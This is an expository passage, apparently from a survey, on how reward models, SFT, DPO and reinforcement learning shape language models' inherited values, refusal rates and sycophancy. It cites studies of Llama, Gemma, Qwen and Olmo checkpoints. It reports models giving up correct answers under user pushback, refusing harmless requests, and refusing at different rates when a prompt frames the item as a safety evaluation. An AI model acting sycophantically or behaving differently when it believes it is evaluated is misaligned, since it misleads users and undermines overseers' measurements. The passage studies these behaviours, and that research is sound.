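| Answer | Gemma | Llama | Implicit reward | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 5% | 50% | 2.30 | 0.63 |
| Love | 60% | 10% | −1.79 | −0.63 |
| A stray piece of code | 0.0000000001% | 0.000001% | 9.21 | 0.00000005 |

The reward for "Freedom" is log(0.50/0.05) = 2.30, and multiplying Gemma's 5 percent by $e^{2.30}$, or 10, gives Llama's 50 percent. The stray code has the highest reward, because Llama makes it 10,000 times as likely as Gemma does, but neither model would ever produce it. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which gives the last column. To test this score, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", then compared it with the original and found that those ten words scored highest.

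In the comparison of Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest weighted score among 85,517 tokens, at 0.50. "Love" scored −0.39, lower than every other token except a formatting mark. The researchers repeated the comparison for 21 pairs of instruction-tuned models, with up to 27 billion parameters for Gemma and 70 billion for Llama, and "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pair. The gap generally grew with model size, but this may be because larger models put more of their probability on a single word, which would widen the gap without changing which word ranks first.

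In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary and implicit reward models on the same preference data and found that the implicit ones depend more on the exact tokens in a response. Raising the implicit reward of one response can leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged, or even lower it. A high score for "Freedom" is therefore weak evidence of a high score for "Liberty", and results for whole word lists are better evidence of a difference in values than results for single words.

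### The same preference data on different starting models

To isolate the effect of the base model, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical data and settings. When trained on Skywork, a set of about 77,000 comparisons, the two models differed most at the start in how they scored words related to agency and communion. Gemma's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and fell for communion words such as "neighbors", while Llama's rose for "families" and fell for "decision". The rankings settled about a third of the way through training, but a gap remained.

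The researchers also trained reward models on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset. The gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models narrowed with more data, but took roughly 100,000 comparisons to close. Developers can collect that many (Olmo 3's preference stage used more than twice as many), but it is not enough for every base model. A reward model built on Qwen 2.5 3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma one, and it still differed from both of the others after 106,000 comparisons.

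The inherited bias may be less durable than it looks, for two reasons. Christian and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and freezes the original ones, so full fine-tuning might remove more of the bias. They also cite two public reward models that still differ strongly after more than 630,000 comparisons, but the developers of those models used a technique designed to preserve the starting model's ability to generate text, and it may preserve that model's biases as well.

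An older Google experiment, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), compared models that differed even less. The researchers pre-trained a small model, T5, five times on the same corpus, changing only the random seed, and built five reward models from each copy. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out preference data. But when two reward models from different pre-training runs each chose the best of 16 new responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Reward models from the same run agreed more often. A random seed is unlikely to give a model a particular set of values, so this is a different effect from the one in Llama and Gemma. It does show that preference data leave many of a reward model's choices undetermined, and that the pre-training run affects some of those choices.

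Neither experiment is about refusal. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) provide the nearest evidence in *RewardBench 2*. They trained reward models from several starting models on the same combined preference data. In one of their tests, the reward model has to pick the appropriate response out of four, mostly to prompts about harmful uses, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

| Starting model | Accuracy on the safety test |
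|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 82.7% |
| The same, after Tulu 3's SFT | 89.8% |
| The same, after Tulu 3's SFT and DPO | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's instruct version | 89.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | 83.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruct version | 79.8% |

The choice of starting model changes accuracy by up to 10 points. The preference data matter about as much. Starting from the Tulu SFT model, accuracy was 81.1 percent with one dataset and 88.0 percent with another. Each figure is for the best of several training runs, so gaps of a point or two mean little. The two base models, from different companies, score nearly the same, and the larger differences appear after post-training. So what a reward model inherits doesn't always come from pre-training. The reward models that Christian and colleagues trained also started from instruction-tuned versions.

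Malik and colleagues also found that reward models inherit a tendency to rank responses from their own base model, or its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models do, whichever preference data they were trained on. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports that high-quality reward models favour the styles of particular language models.

### Reward models without human labels

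Training a reward model without human judgements can show how much those judgements add. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a pre-trained Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of responses by which was more "helpful, harmless, and honest". Their algorithm searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others and no two labels contradict each other. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train an assistant. On average, this assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

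Another Anthropic reward model did the scoring and may share some of the same inherited preferences, and people chose the three adjectives. Even so, the pre-trained model evidently had a usable concept of harmlessness before it was given any comparisons. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) applies the method to moral judgements and reports an accuracy of 71.3 to 75.4 percent, close to that of a reward model with human supervision.

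The method fails when a preference is arbitrary. Wen and colleagues built a dataset in which the poem labelled better was always the one that mentioned the sun, and their algorithm did no better than guessing. A company's particular rules, such as which medical questions to answer, are probably less arbitrary than that preference but more arbitrary than a preference for harmlessness.

Political leanings are harder to attribute. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) describes reward models trained only to prefer true statements to false ones, on data without explicitly political content. They still gave higher scores to left-leaning statements than to right-leaning ones in 11 of 12 cases. This leaning could come from the base models or from subtler patterns in the truthfulness data.

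### What a before-and-after comparison measures

Suppose an SFT model answers the question about the greatest thing with "freedom" half the time and "love" the other half. Two reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, learn from the same human comparisons, none of which involve freedom or love. The Llama-based model scores "freedom" 0.2 higher than "love", and the Gemma-based model scores "love" 0.2 higher. With $\beta=0.1$, the RLHF formula multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4. An assistant trained with the Llama-based reward model would therefore say "freedom" 88 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for one trained with the Gemma-based model.

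A researcher who trained only the first assistant would see a rise from 50 to 88 percent during the preference stage, but would be wrong to conclude that human preferences caused it. Removing the reward model wouldn't identify the cause, because that removes both the human comparisons and the inherited scores. To separate their effects, the researcher has to keep the comparisons and the SFT model fixed and change only the model from which the reward model starts. DPO has no separate reward model from which the assistant could inherit tendencies, but the models that write or judge the preference data can still pass on their own, as Qwen did with sycophancy.

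A reward model's inherited tendency to score harmful text low might also explain why reinforcement learning for helpfulness alone made OpenAI's Helpful-PPO safer. But the effect must have been weak on requests that call for a refusal, because the reward model did not score refusals above disallowed content.

Researchers do not yet know how much the inherited values affect the finished assistant. Christian and colleagues inferred an effect from the top-scoring tokens but did not train an assistant against their reward models. Most of their evidence also comes from single words. The 2025 study found similar patterns in answers of several tokens, but assistants normally write paragraphs. One-word answers to grand questions are probably rare in preference data, so training had few chances to correct the inherited scores. Harmful requests are common in safety data, so inherited values may have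 less influence on how the reward model scores responses to them. The comparisons can certainly outweigh inherited values, as when a gap in OpenAI's data produced a model that refused everything.

Experiments that did train a language model give partial answers. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reinforcement learning fits a model closely to the particular reward model it trains against, and that the scores other reward models give its responses then diverge more. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3's SFT model against 17 reward models and found that those built from a different starting model often failed to improve it, even when they did well on the benchmark. However, their tests measured general skills, not values or refusals.

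Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, trained instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models on two preference datasets, with both DPO and PPO. They measured how the models weigh two values, honesty and kindness, against each other, for example when a friend asks about a bad cake. Qwen gave more weight to being informative than Llama did, and the difference lasted through training on either dataset. It comes from the models being trained rather than from a reward model, because the DPO runs had no reward model and the PPO runs all used the same one. On one measure, how informative rather than kind the speaker wants to appear, the four PPO runs ended up close together, while the DPO runs stayed apart. The shared reward model, which was built on Llama 3, may be the reason.

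## How much base models already refuse, and what each later stage adds

Models trained without any safety data still gave many safe answers, and the removal experiments could not show where this behaviour came from. A more direct test is to give harmful requests to the base model, before it is trained as an assistant, and again after each later stage.

### Base models that refuse

In a 2024 experiment, three base models refused on average 48 percent of 100 harmful requests, and their chat versions refused 90 percent. Many researchers at the time assumed instead that models learn to refuse only during fine-tuning. The base models were Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion, and Meta's first LLaMA with 7 billion. The experimenters counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI".

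Both groups refused only 3 percent of harmless requests. The base models refused harmful requests far more often than that, so their refusals were not just a general failure to answer. If the figures are taken at face value, chat training accounts for 42 of the 90 points. The models are small and old, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

Qwen's and Gemma's refusals often read like a chatbot's. LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests, but in short, blunt statements, whereas Vicuna, a chat model built on it, gave long moral explanations. The difference matters because Meta collected LLaMA 1's web text before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so that text could not have included ChatGPT's refusals.

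### What a base model has already read

Qwen and Gemma are not base models in the old sense of a network trained on whatever the web contains. Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to write some of the pre-training text for Qwen 2 and, as it had done for previous versions, added instruction data. Google filtered unsafe material out of Gemma 2's pre-training text. A critic can therefore argue that the experiment found refusals in models whose pre-training already included some safety training.

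Such data can produce refusals in several ways. People post conversations with chatbots online, refusals included, and developers' web crawls pick them up. Instruction data and synthetic text often come from finished assistants, which have their own habits of refusing. Filtering adds no refusals, but it can still make them more likely. Suppose that on the unfiltered web, 100 harmful questions receive 60 answers, 20 refusals and 20 changes of subject. If a filter removes 50 of the answers, refusals rise from 20 percent of the replies to 40 percent, although nobody has written a new one. (The numbers are invented.)

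If a base model learned to say "As an AI" from ChatGPT conversations posted online, it learned the phrase in pre-training, but the phrase came from OpenAI's post-training of ChatGPT. Testing the base model can show that it learned the phrase in pre-training, but not where the phrase came from.

LLaMA 1 and Pythia 12B are counterexamples to the strongest version of the objection, that all base-model refusals are copied from ChatGPT. Pythia 12B is an open model trained on the Pile, a public text collection from 2020, before ChatGPT's release. It refused 13 percent of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant". Some refusal evidently comes from ordinary text. One likely source is the many people online who reply to requests by saying they can't help or don't know how.

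That explanation also limits what can be concluded from the LLaMA 1 result. A model that says it doesn't know how to pick a lock may be unable to explain it, or may be imitating someone who can't. Neither counts as a constraint here, because a constraint requires that the model could have complied. Counting stock phrases can't distinguish these cases from real refusals. LLaMA 1 is also a weak model that sometimes repeated the instruction, so its blunt style may reflect its limited ability as much as the date of its training data. Its behaviour also doesn't show how many of Qwen's and Gemma's refusals came from chatbot text. A later section covers the separate question of whether base and chat models represent refusal in the same way internally.

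Olmo 3's base model is "contaminated" by design because its mid-training included assistant conversations, but the Allen Institute also released a checkpoint from before that phase. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests the two separately to see how well a model's explanations of itself help predict its behaviour. Comparing how often the two refuse would show how much mid-training contributes to refusal. The Olmo results below start from the finished base model, so their baseline includes any refusals learned in mid-training.

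### The same base model, different refusal rates

Chat models are trained to use a fixed conversation format, but for a base model the researcher has to choose a text that a refusal or an answer would naturally follow. In the 2024 experiment, Qwen's base model worked with the chat format of its finished version. Gemma's base model mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense, so the experimenters had to alter the format slightly before testing it.

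A base model's refusal rate can depend heavily on the prompt. Pythia's rose from 13 to 100 percent when the prompt began with a description of a "helpful, detailed, and polite" assistant, though many of the refusals were claims of inability. The model predicts what the character in the text would say, and a polite assistant is more likely to refuse than an unspecified one.

In a pilot experiment in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) found that even a single clause can shift the refusal rate. They gave 20 test items to the base and instruct versions of Olmo 3 7B, introducing each item as part of an internal safety evaluation, a message from a user in a live interaction, or a standalone request. A language model then classified the replies without seeing the introduction.

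| Introduction | Base model refuses | Instruct model refuses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 25.7% | 59.3% | 33.6 points |
| Live user | 36.4% | 55.0% | 18.6 points |
| Standalone request | 25.7% | 47.5% | 21.8 points |

Post-training appears to add between 19 and 34 points of refusal, depending on a clause in the prompt's introduction that doesn't change the task. The base model refused most when the clause described a live user, and the instruct model refused most when it described an evaluation. The exact sizes are uncertain because there were only 20 items, but a comparison that used one introduction would miss the variation.

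The base model's replies averaged 433 tokens, compared with 31 for the instruct model. Burnat and Davidson learned nothing useful from searching such long, rambling text for stock refusal phrases, the method used in the 2024 experiment. Between 43 and 55 percent of the base model's replies neither refused nor gave harmful help, so the model would look safer to a researcher who counts harmful answers than to one who counts refusals.

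This may explain part of the disagreement about base models. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training in many languages, reports almost no refusals from base models and concludes that they acquire safety largely during instruction tuning. Its models, requests, languages and scoring methods all differ from those behind the 48 percent figure, and any of these differences could account for much of the gap.

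### When nonsense counts as safe

Automatic judges are least reliable on incoherent text, which base models produce more often than chat models. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) raised the temperature of a fine-tuned Olmo 3 model, making its choice of each token more random, until its output became incoherent. The share of replies that one judge rated as fulfilling harmful requests fell from 14.7 percent at the lowest temperature to zero at the highest. This happened because the model could no longer write a usable answer to anything, not because it had become more careful.

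The opposite error is also possible. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned chat models on multiple-choice questions. Some of the models then answered safety questions with a single character, and Meta's classifier Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. Base models pose the same difficulty, because a classifier trained to assess proper answers has no sound basis for assessing meaningless text.

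A base model's refusal rate can't be worked out from its unsafe rate alone. If 39 percent of its answers are unsafe, the other 61 percent include changes of subject, repetitions of the question and nonsense as well as refusals.

### Twelve checkpoints of Olmo 3

Latif and colleagues also ran the most detailed test so far of how safety changes from stage to stage. They tested twelve checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B: the base model, three stages each of the Instruct and Think versions, and five models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base. Instruct answers at once, while Think writes out its reasoning first. They used 436 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each final answer was safe. The last column of the table comes from SORRY-Bench's own judge, which rates whether the model fulfilled the request.

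| Checkpoint | Unsafe on SORRY-Bench | Unsafe on AILuminate | Fulfilled on SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% | 55.4% |
| Instruct after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% | 14.2% |
| Instruct after DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% | 24.9% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% | 24.1% |
| Think after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% | 34.9% |
| Think after DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% | 46.3% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% | 34.6% |

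Nearly all the improvement came by the end of SFT. On SORRY-Bench, the Instruct model's unsafe rate had fallen by 36.0 points by then, slightly more than the 35.1 points it fell over the whole of post-training. On AILuminate, it fell by 30.6 points by the end of SFT but only 25.6 points overall, so the later stages reversed about a sixth of the improvement. DPO raised the unsafe rate in both branches on both benchmarks. Reinforcement learning, the last stage, then lowered it in every case except Instruct on AILuminate.

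The large fall came with SFT rather than DPO, which suggests that preference comparisons did not teach Olmo 3 to refuse. The result fits the *Tulu 3* experiment, in which leaving the safety datasets out of SFT made the model much less safe. Preferences could still have influenced refusal indirectly, through the SFT answers that GPT-4.1 wrote.

Small differences in the table mean little. Latif and colleagues ran the Instruct SFT checkpoint twice with identical settings and got 3.0 and 3.9 percent unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench. That 0.9-point gap is as large as the difference between this checkpoint and the final model. On AILuminate the two runs gave 4.8 and 5.4 percent, so the final model's 9.8 percent is probably a real deterioration. Fulfilled requests, as scored by the SORRY-Bench judge, also rose by 11 points after DPO in each branch.

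### Why the checkpoints do not isolate a cause

Latif and colleagues gave the base model the requests as plain text to complete, but gave the later models the requests in chat format. Format strongly affects base models, so some of the 36-point difference between the base model and the SFT model may be due to format rather than SFT.

The stages differ in data as well as method. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that one of Olmo 3's safety datasets, CoCoNot, supplied 10,957 examples for SFT and 2,203 for DPO. DPO might have looked more effective if the Olmo team had used the larger set for it, or had applied it to a model that had seen no safety examples. DPO also came after SFT, when only 3.0 percent of the SORRY-Bench answers were unsafe, so it could lower that rate by at most 3 points but could raise it by much more.

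The five models that skipped SFT and DPO show how hard it is to identify the cause. The Olmo team trained each from the base model with reinforcement learning, and none of the training runs targeted safety.

| Reinforcement learning on | Unsafe on SORRY-Bench | Unsafe on AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Precise instruction following | 10.3% | 13.9% |
| A mix of tasks | 20.2% | 25.8% |
| Code | 25.7% | 32.8% |
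| Mathematics | 35.1% | 39.2% |
| General chat | 55.7% | 59.3% |

Training the model to follow instructions exactly, such as keeping to a format, cut the unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench from 39.0 to 10.3 percent, four fifths of the reduction reached by the SFT checkpoint. Perhaps the training brought out assistant behaviour that the base model had already been exposed to in mid-training. Or the model may have learned to satisfy the literal wording of a request with text that would not help a criminal. Latif and colleagues did not investigate which. Training on general chat made the model less safe than the base, so whether reinforcement learning increases or reduces refusal depends on what it rewards.

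SFT does not add the most refusals in every version of Olmo 3 either. Ettinger and colleagues tested the 32-billion-parameter Think model on harmful requests disguised with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's refusals. It refused 17.6 percent of them after SFT, 17.5 percent after DPO and 25.6 percent after reinforcement learning. Longer reinforcement learning raised the rate to 71.7 percent. The model also answered fewer harmless requests written in the same style, down from 99.7 to 92.3 percent. Results from this model alone would suggest that reinforcement learning matters most.

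### What DPO changes

A model that gives more unsafe answers after DPO may still be able to refuse. Ettinger and colleagues' own tests of the 7B Instruct model produced more mixed results.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful requests (HarmBench) | 87.7% | 94.3% | 94.9% |
| Harmful requests refused despite a well-known jailbreak (DoAnythingNow) | 90.0% | 82.9% | 75.2% |
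| Harmful requests refused despite a disguise (WildJailbreak) | 80.9% | 72.5% | 69.1% |
| Harmless requests answered, written in the same style (WildJailbreak) | 88.1% | 96.4% | 98.0% |

DPO made the model safer on HarmBench, which contains mostly undisguised requests, but less safe when a request came with a jailbreak. It also made the model more willing to answer harmless requests that look suspicious. On WildJailbreak, the SFT model refused 80.9 percent of the harmful requests and 11.9 percent of the harmless ones, a gap of 69.0 points. After DPO, it refused 72.5 and 3.6 percent, a gap of 68.9. By this rough measure, the model distinguished the two about as well as before but was more willing to answer anything written like a jailbreak. A safety test made up only of harmful requests would show the increase in harmful answers but not the decrease in needless refusals.

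At 32 billion parameters the trade-off was worse. With DPO, refusals of disguised harmful requests fell from 83.5 to 51.5 percent, and the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests shrank from 70 to 51 points. The 7B Think model became slightly safer with DPO on most of the Olmo team's tests of harmful requests, but Latif and colleagues found it less safe on both of theirs. The direction of DPO's effect therefore depends on which requests researchers choose. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that refusal also weakened in small Olmo 2 models, in an experiment on the last part of pre-training that a later section discusses.

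All these tests measure whether a model refuses a single request. Constraints can also differ in how well they hold when the surrounding text encourages the model to break them, and DPO does better in this respect. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, studied Olmo 3.1 32B at successive stages. Before a harmful request, they showed the model sample exchanges in which an assistant complied with requests, some harmful and others harmless.

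After SFT, adding more of the harmless examples made the model more likely to comply with the harmful request. Dai and Patel could no longer detect this effect after DPO, and it did not return with reinforcement learning. They tentatively suggest that refusal seems linked to general cooperativeness in the SFT model but not in the DPO model, though they did not examine the models' internals to check.

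This is compatible with the results from the twelve checkpoints. SFT can teach a model to refuse most harmful requests while leaving its refusals sensitive to the tone of the conversation, and DPO can reduce that sensitivity while also making the model less likely to refuse some requests. The constraint would therefore appear to come from SFT if we measured only the refusal rate on single prompts, and from DPO if we measured only how stable the refusals are against harmless examples.

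Dai and Patel's result has the same weakness as the other comparisons of released checkpoints. The Olmo team included multi-turn conversations in its preference data for the Instruct models, so practice with longer conversations could have produced the effect, rather than learning from preferences itself. The effect of harmless examples also varies between model families. In the finished versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B, these examples made the models less likely to comply with harmful requests.

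## Sycophancy: why studies of the same models disagree

A model that gives up a correct answer because the user objects has broken a constraint on its behaviour. Researchers usually attribute this to preference-based fine-tuning, where the model learns to agree with users because people like agreement and rate it highly. The first measurements did not fit this explanation, and recent studies of the same open models still attribute the behaviour to different stages of training.

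### An early dispute about base models

In 2022 a team at Anthropic led by Ethan Perez wrote thousands of questions in which an imaginary user gives a short biography, states an opinion and asks the model for its own. The model chooses between two answers, and the one that matches the user's opinion counts as sycophantic. Models with 22 billion parameters or more strongly preferred the matching answer. The amount of RLHF made little difference, and models with none agreed about as often as the rest. The team found this worrying but perhaps to be expected, since people in online discussions often talk to others who share their views.

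A pseudonymous blogger ran one set of these questions on OpenAI's models and got a different result. The base model davinci agreed with the user 53.7 percent of the time and the newer davinci-002 53.5 percent, where 50 percent means no preference. The rate did not rise with model size, and only some of the fine-tuned models were clearly sycophantic. Someone with access to the base version of GPT-4 later reported a rate of 56.7 percent for that model.

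Readers of the blog post asked whether differences in method explained the disagreement. The blogger's prompt had left out the words "I believe the best answer is", but adding them changed the rates by only a few points, sometimes downwards. Counting how often the sycophantic answer was more probable, instead of averaging its probability, also made little difference. One commenter asked whether Anthropic's "zero steps" model was a true base model. Before starting RLHF, Anthropic had trained some models to imitate the effect of a prompt with 14 sample conversations, and such a model would already behave like a polite assistant. But Perez had said that the team did not use this technique in the study, so the disagreement remained unexplained.

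### When optimising a reward raises agreement

The usual explanation also needs a condition, because a reward model might just as well favour corrections. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what that condition is. They consider a prompt $x$ in which the user holds a false belief, and sort the possible responses into those that endorse the belief and those that correct it. Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's responses that agree, and $p^*$ the share after ideal RLHF. With $\beta$ as the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, as in the earlier formulas,

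$$p^*-p=\frac{p\,(1-p)}{Z(x)}\,\big(m_{\text{agree}}-m_{\text{correct}}\big)$$

Here $m_{\text{agree}}$ is the average of $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over the starting model's agreeing responses, $m_{\text{correct}}$ is the same average over its corrections, and $Z(x)$ is positive. RLHF therefore raises agreement if the agreeing responses have the higher average, and lowers it if the corrections do.

Suppose a user claims that the Sahara is the largest desert on Earth (Antarctica is larger). The starting model agrees 20 percent of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing response 0.2 higher than every correction. With $\beta=0.1$, the trained model agrees 65 percent of the time. If corrections score 0.2 higher instead, the rate falls to 3 percent. If the starting model agrees only once in a thousand times, the rate rises to 7 in a thousand when agreement scores 0.2 higher, because $p(1-p)$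 is then close to zero.

Because the formula averages exponentials, a few very high scores can outweigh many low ones. Suppose all corrections score 0.3, nine out of ten agreeing responses score 0, and the tenth scores 1 because it is especially charming. Agreeing responses then average 0.1, below the corrections' 0.3. With $\beta=1$, agreement falls from 20 to 18 percent. With $\beta=0.1$, it rises to 96 percent, because the trained model gives the charming response almost every time. Comparing average scores reliably predicts whether agreement will rise or fall only when optimisation is weak, meaning $\beta$ is large.

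The reward model learns its scores from labelers' choices between agreeing and correcting responses. For each pair, Shapira and colleagues convert the probability that labelers prefer the agreeing response into log-odds, then average across pairs. If the preferences fit the standard reward-model formula, a positive average means that agreement gets the higher mean reward. The average can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. For example, if an agreeing response beats nine corrections by 55 percent to 45 but loses to a tenth by 90 to 10, the average is slightly negative. The researchers also conjecture that the bias toward agreement is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt rates the responses, since that person may share the mistake in it.

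To find out how often real reward models meet the condition, Shapira and colleagues added a user's wrong belief or an objection to the model's answer to factual questions. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. They then drew several responses from an SFT model and kept the one with the highest reward. Drawing more responses made the selected one more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less likely on the others.

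Preference training can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the reward and the test questions. In this experiment, the reward favoured corrections on most prompts, but a model trained with PPO was still more sycophantic overall than its SFT version. According to the theory, subtracting just enough from the reward for agreeing responses would stop sycophancy from rising. In the first Sahara example, that penalty is 0.2. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty, and applying it requires a reliable way to detect agreement.

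### Three pipelines and three benchmarks

If sycophancy came mainly from preference training, models should show little of it after SFT and much more after the preference stage. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three benchmarks to test the checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face.

SycEval tests whether a model keeps a correct answer, using 500 school mathematics problems and 500 medical questions. After each correct answer, GPT-5.5 argued for a particular wrong one in four ways, from simple contradiction to an invented journal article. The score is the share of these attempts that made the model switch to a wrong answer. The second benchmark consists of the Anthropic opinion questions. The third, ELEPHANT, covers requests for advice, including posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they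 behaved badly. It measures how often a model validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing.

| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tulu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
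| Opinions | Olmo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tulu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tulu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. It lowered the score in four others, so the average change over all nine was only 0.3 points. Yang and colleagues point out that every SFT checkpoint's score was already at least 92 percent of its model's score after preference training.

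That last figure understates the preference stage's importance in some cases. On the opinion questions, a model with no tendency to agree would score 50 percent, and Tulu 3's base model already scored 72.1. The score rose 19.9 points by the end of DPO, and DPO contributed 7.2 of them, more than a third. Olmo 3's largest rise on these questions, 11.7 points, came from RLVR, after preference training had ended. Yang and colleagues do not identify the cause.

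The totals also hide changes in opposite directions. After DPO, Olmo 3 gave up correct answers more often in mathematics (46.9 to 53.5 percent) but less often in medicine (86.7 to 82.2 percent). On the Reddit posts, it validated the poster's feelings more often (74.0 to 87.6 percent) but accepted the poster's framing less often (87.7 to 70.5 percent). Whether DPO made the model more sycophantic towards the posters depends on which of these two behaviours we care about.

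The base-model scores are the least certain. Only 15 to 48 percent of the base models' replies to the ELEPHANT prompts were coherent and relevant, and the table counts only those. In SycEval, when the objection came after the model's answer, the prompt for base models ended with "Revised Answer:", which implies that the answer should change. The test also has no neutral follow-up, so some answers may have changed because the model is unreliable, not because the user pushed back.

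### Which training data look sycophantic

Yang and colleagues also tried to find out which data teach sycophancy. They gave each finished model 450 opinion questions twice, once with the answer that agrees with the user and once with the other answer. They took the average difference between the model's internal activations in the two cases as a "sycophancy direction", then measured how strongly samples of the training data activated it.

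SFT and preference data had similar average scores in SmolLM3, but the SFT data scored higher in Tulu 3 and the preference data scored higher in Olmo 3. However, the models saw 7 to 43 times as many examples in SFT as in preference training, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family were SFT datasets. The researchers conclude that exposure to sycophancy is probably greatest during SFT.

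We should be cautious about this conclusion because the direction may not measure sycophancy very well. In Olmo 3 and Tulu 3, the datasets that score highest on it consist of mathematics problems about imaginary people. Adding the direction to Tulu 3's activations clearly made its replies more sycophantic, but the effect in Olmo 3 was small. Adding a large amount of it also pushed models towards answering "Agree" even when the user's view was "Disagree".

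Average scores are also a poor guide to what a model learns from DPO, because DPO trains it on the difference between two responses. Yang and colleagues found that preferred responses activated the direction more than rejected ones in all three families. A dataset with an unremarkable average can therefore still push the model towards sycophancy.

Assistants that had already been through preference training wrote much of the SFT data in these pipelines, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not trace this influence.

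### How neutral-looking pairs transfer sycophancy

In the study by Blank and colleagues described earlier, DPO raised the rate at which Olmo 3 gave up correct answers from 12 to 32 percent. The researchers asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first, and followed each with 11 objections, such as "Are you sure?" and "That's wrong! Try again."

Blank and colleagues searched the preference data for pairs that might reward giving way to the user. Only 4 percent of the pairs contain a conversation with several turns, and the user corrects a fact in just 11. In those 11, both responses do what the user asks, and the preferred one is simply better written or more complete. The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 5 judge which responses endorsed the user's position, and about 6 percent of both preferred and rejected responses did. When only one response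 in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was preferred only 10.6 percent of the time. So the bias that Shapira and colleagues describe, in which labelers reward agreement with a mistake, can't easily explain the result.

The experiment with reversed labels suggests that the effect of preference training depends on which models wrote the responses. If one model wrote all the preferred responses and another wrote all the rejected ones, the reward that best fits the labels is the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities. Training on this reward moves the student in the direction from the rejected model to the preferred one, which can change behaviours that none of the examples show.

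Blank and colleagues tested this by generating new responses with 15 pairs of models and training a copy of Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint on each pair's responses. The table shows seven of the results. The figures in brackets show how often the models that wrote the responses give way themselves.

| Preferred responses from | Rejected responses from | Olmo 3 gives way after DPO (12.5% before) |
|---|---|---|
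| Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | 28.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | 22.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | 5.1% |
| Olmo 2 7B (46.4%) | Olmo 2 32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| Olmo 2 32B (27.1%) | Olmo 2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |

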